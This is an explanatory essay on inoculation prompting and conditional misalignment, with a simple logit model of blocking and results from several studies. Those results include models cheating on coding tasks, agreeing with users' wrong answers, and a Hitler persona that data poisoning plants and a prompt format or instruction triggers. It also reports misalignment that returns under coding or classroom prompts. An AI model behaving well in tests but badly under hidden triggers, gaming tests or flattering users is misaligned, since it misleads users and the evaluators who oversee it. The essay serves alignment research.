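*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes reinforcement learning work by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In 2025, they used inoculation prompting while training production models and found that it substantially reduced emergent misalignment. They also found a model that still misbehaved in certain contexts after further training on human feedback.

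### Less surprise, or a better explanation?

Tan and colleagues suggest that the model detects malice in the training data and that the added line accounts for it, so the model doesn't need to become more malicious in general. They also suggest that the line makes the data less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change. The reduced surprise could be enough to prevent the general change without any reasoning about causes.

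Let a be a model's general tendency towards a trait and b its extra tendency when a particular prompt is present, both in logits. If every training example contains the prompt, each update raises a and b by the same amount, proportional to 1 − p, where p is the current probability of the trait. Suppose a starts at −4 and training stops when p reaches 98 per cent, a logit of 4.

| Prompt in training | Trait before training, with that prompt | Trait after training, with that prompt | Trait after training, without it |
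|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 98% | 98% |
| Irrelevant | 2% | 98% | 50% |
| Asks for the trait | 88% | 98% | 5% |

The prompt that asks for the trait already adds 6 to the logit, so training has to add only 2 more. Half of that goes to b, the general tendency, which rises from −4 to −3. This is blocking, and the prompt plays the role of Kamin's trained noise. The totals would be the same in reinforcement learning if rewards pushed p up to 98 per cent, because every increase would still be split equally between a and b.

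Several results fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training generally worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. Irrelevant instructions did much worse. After Tan and colleagues taught a small Qwen model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, though it had not worked before. A similar association between "Alice" and capital letters had a weaker effect.

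Other results are harder to reconcile with it. None of the prompts for the Qwen programming model made it cheat before training, yet they still protected the model. With another model, an example of a cheat had no effect on behaviour before training but worked well as an inoculation. Conversely, three instructions produced a great deal of agreement with users' wrong answers but little protection. Counting cheats may be too crude, since a prompt could make cheating text much more probable without making it likely enough to appear. Measuring how probable each prompt makes the training answers would be a better test.

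### When the behaviour comes back

Dubiński and colleagues tested surprise more directly by training GPT-4.1 on its own answers. They instructed it to answer trivia questions wrongly, so its false answers should have been fairly unsurprising to it. They discarded any answer with a word beginning with "a", so that the model would still have something to learn, and trained it on the rest with the same instruction. When that instruction was present, the trained model gave misaligned answers to other questions 11.6 per cent of the time, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on a different model's answers. In experiments with two other models, such misaligned answers became more common as the training text became less probable to the model. Training on a model's own answers substantially reduced the problem in DeepSeek-V3.1 but not in Qwen3-32B.

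The same group's results count against the stronger sense of explaining away, in which the learner infers why the behaviour occurred. They trained GPT-4.1 on 90 innocuous answers that matched Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. When a question used the distinctive format of those 90 answers, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training reduced this rate to at most 1 per cent in seven of ten models. With the instruction restored, nine of the ten gave their name as Hitler nearly every time. The researchers excluded the tenth because inoculation had failed in it.

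The persona also returned, though much less consistently, with the prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters". If the models had attributed the persona only to being asked for it, a prompt forbidding it should not have brought it back. They seem to have tied the persona partly to the wording of the instruction. Models trained with a different inoculation prompt showed the persona only when given prompts very similar to that one.

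Including a good reason for the behaviour in the training data did not prevent this either. Betley and colleagues had found that models stayed well behaved if the users in the training data asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1 and found almost no misalignment in ordinary tests, but a misalignment rate of 7.1 per cent when the question mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

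Models can also learn such conditions when the training data contain no explanation. After training on one part insecure code to four parts ordinary conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in standard tests, but 22.3 per cent of the time when told to format its answer like code. In a separate experiment that began with training on insecure code alone, further training on 10,000 harmless conversations reduced the rate of misaligned answers with the coding prompt to 0.41 per cent, still about ten times the rate without it.

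"Explaining away" is therefore a fair description of where the credit goes, since some of the credit that would otherwise have gone to a general tendency is assigned to the prompt. It is less convincing as a description of how this happens, because a shared error, together with generalisation to similar prompts, accounts for more of the results. Training changed the policy in these experiments, and a safer policy in one context could coexist with a worse one in another.

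Wichers and colleagues saw preliminary signs that inoculation protected less well over longer training, perhaps because the model's original understanding of the instruction weakened. Inoculation also made two of the six models they tested more likely to misbehave when asked.

Models that reason before answering are more like Turner's agent, because they can write out the reason for an action before taking it. Dubiński and colleagues found that including such reasoning in the training data reduced conditional misalignment but did not remove it. The reasoning might help by supplying an explanation, or only by making the answer more predictable. Researchers could test this by comparing two sets of reasoning that make the answers equally probable, only one of which mentions the instruction. If the set that mentions it gave better protection, that would be evidence that the explanation itself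 matters.
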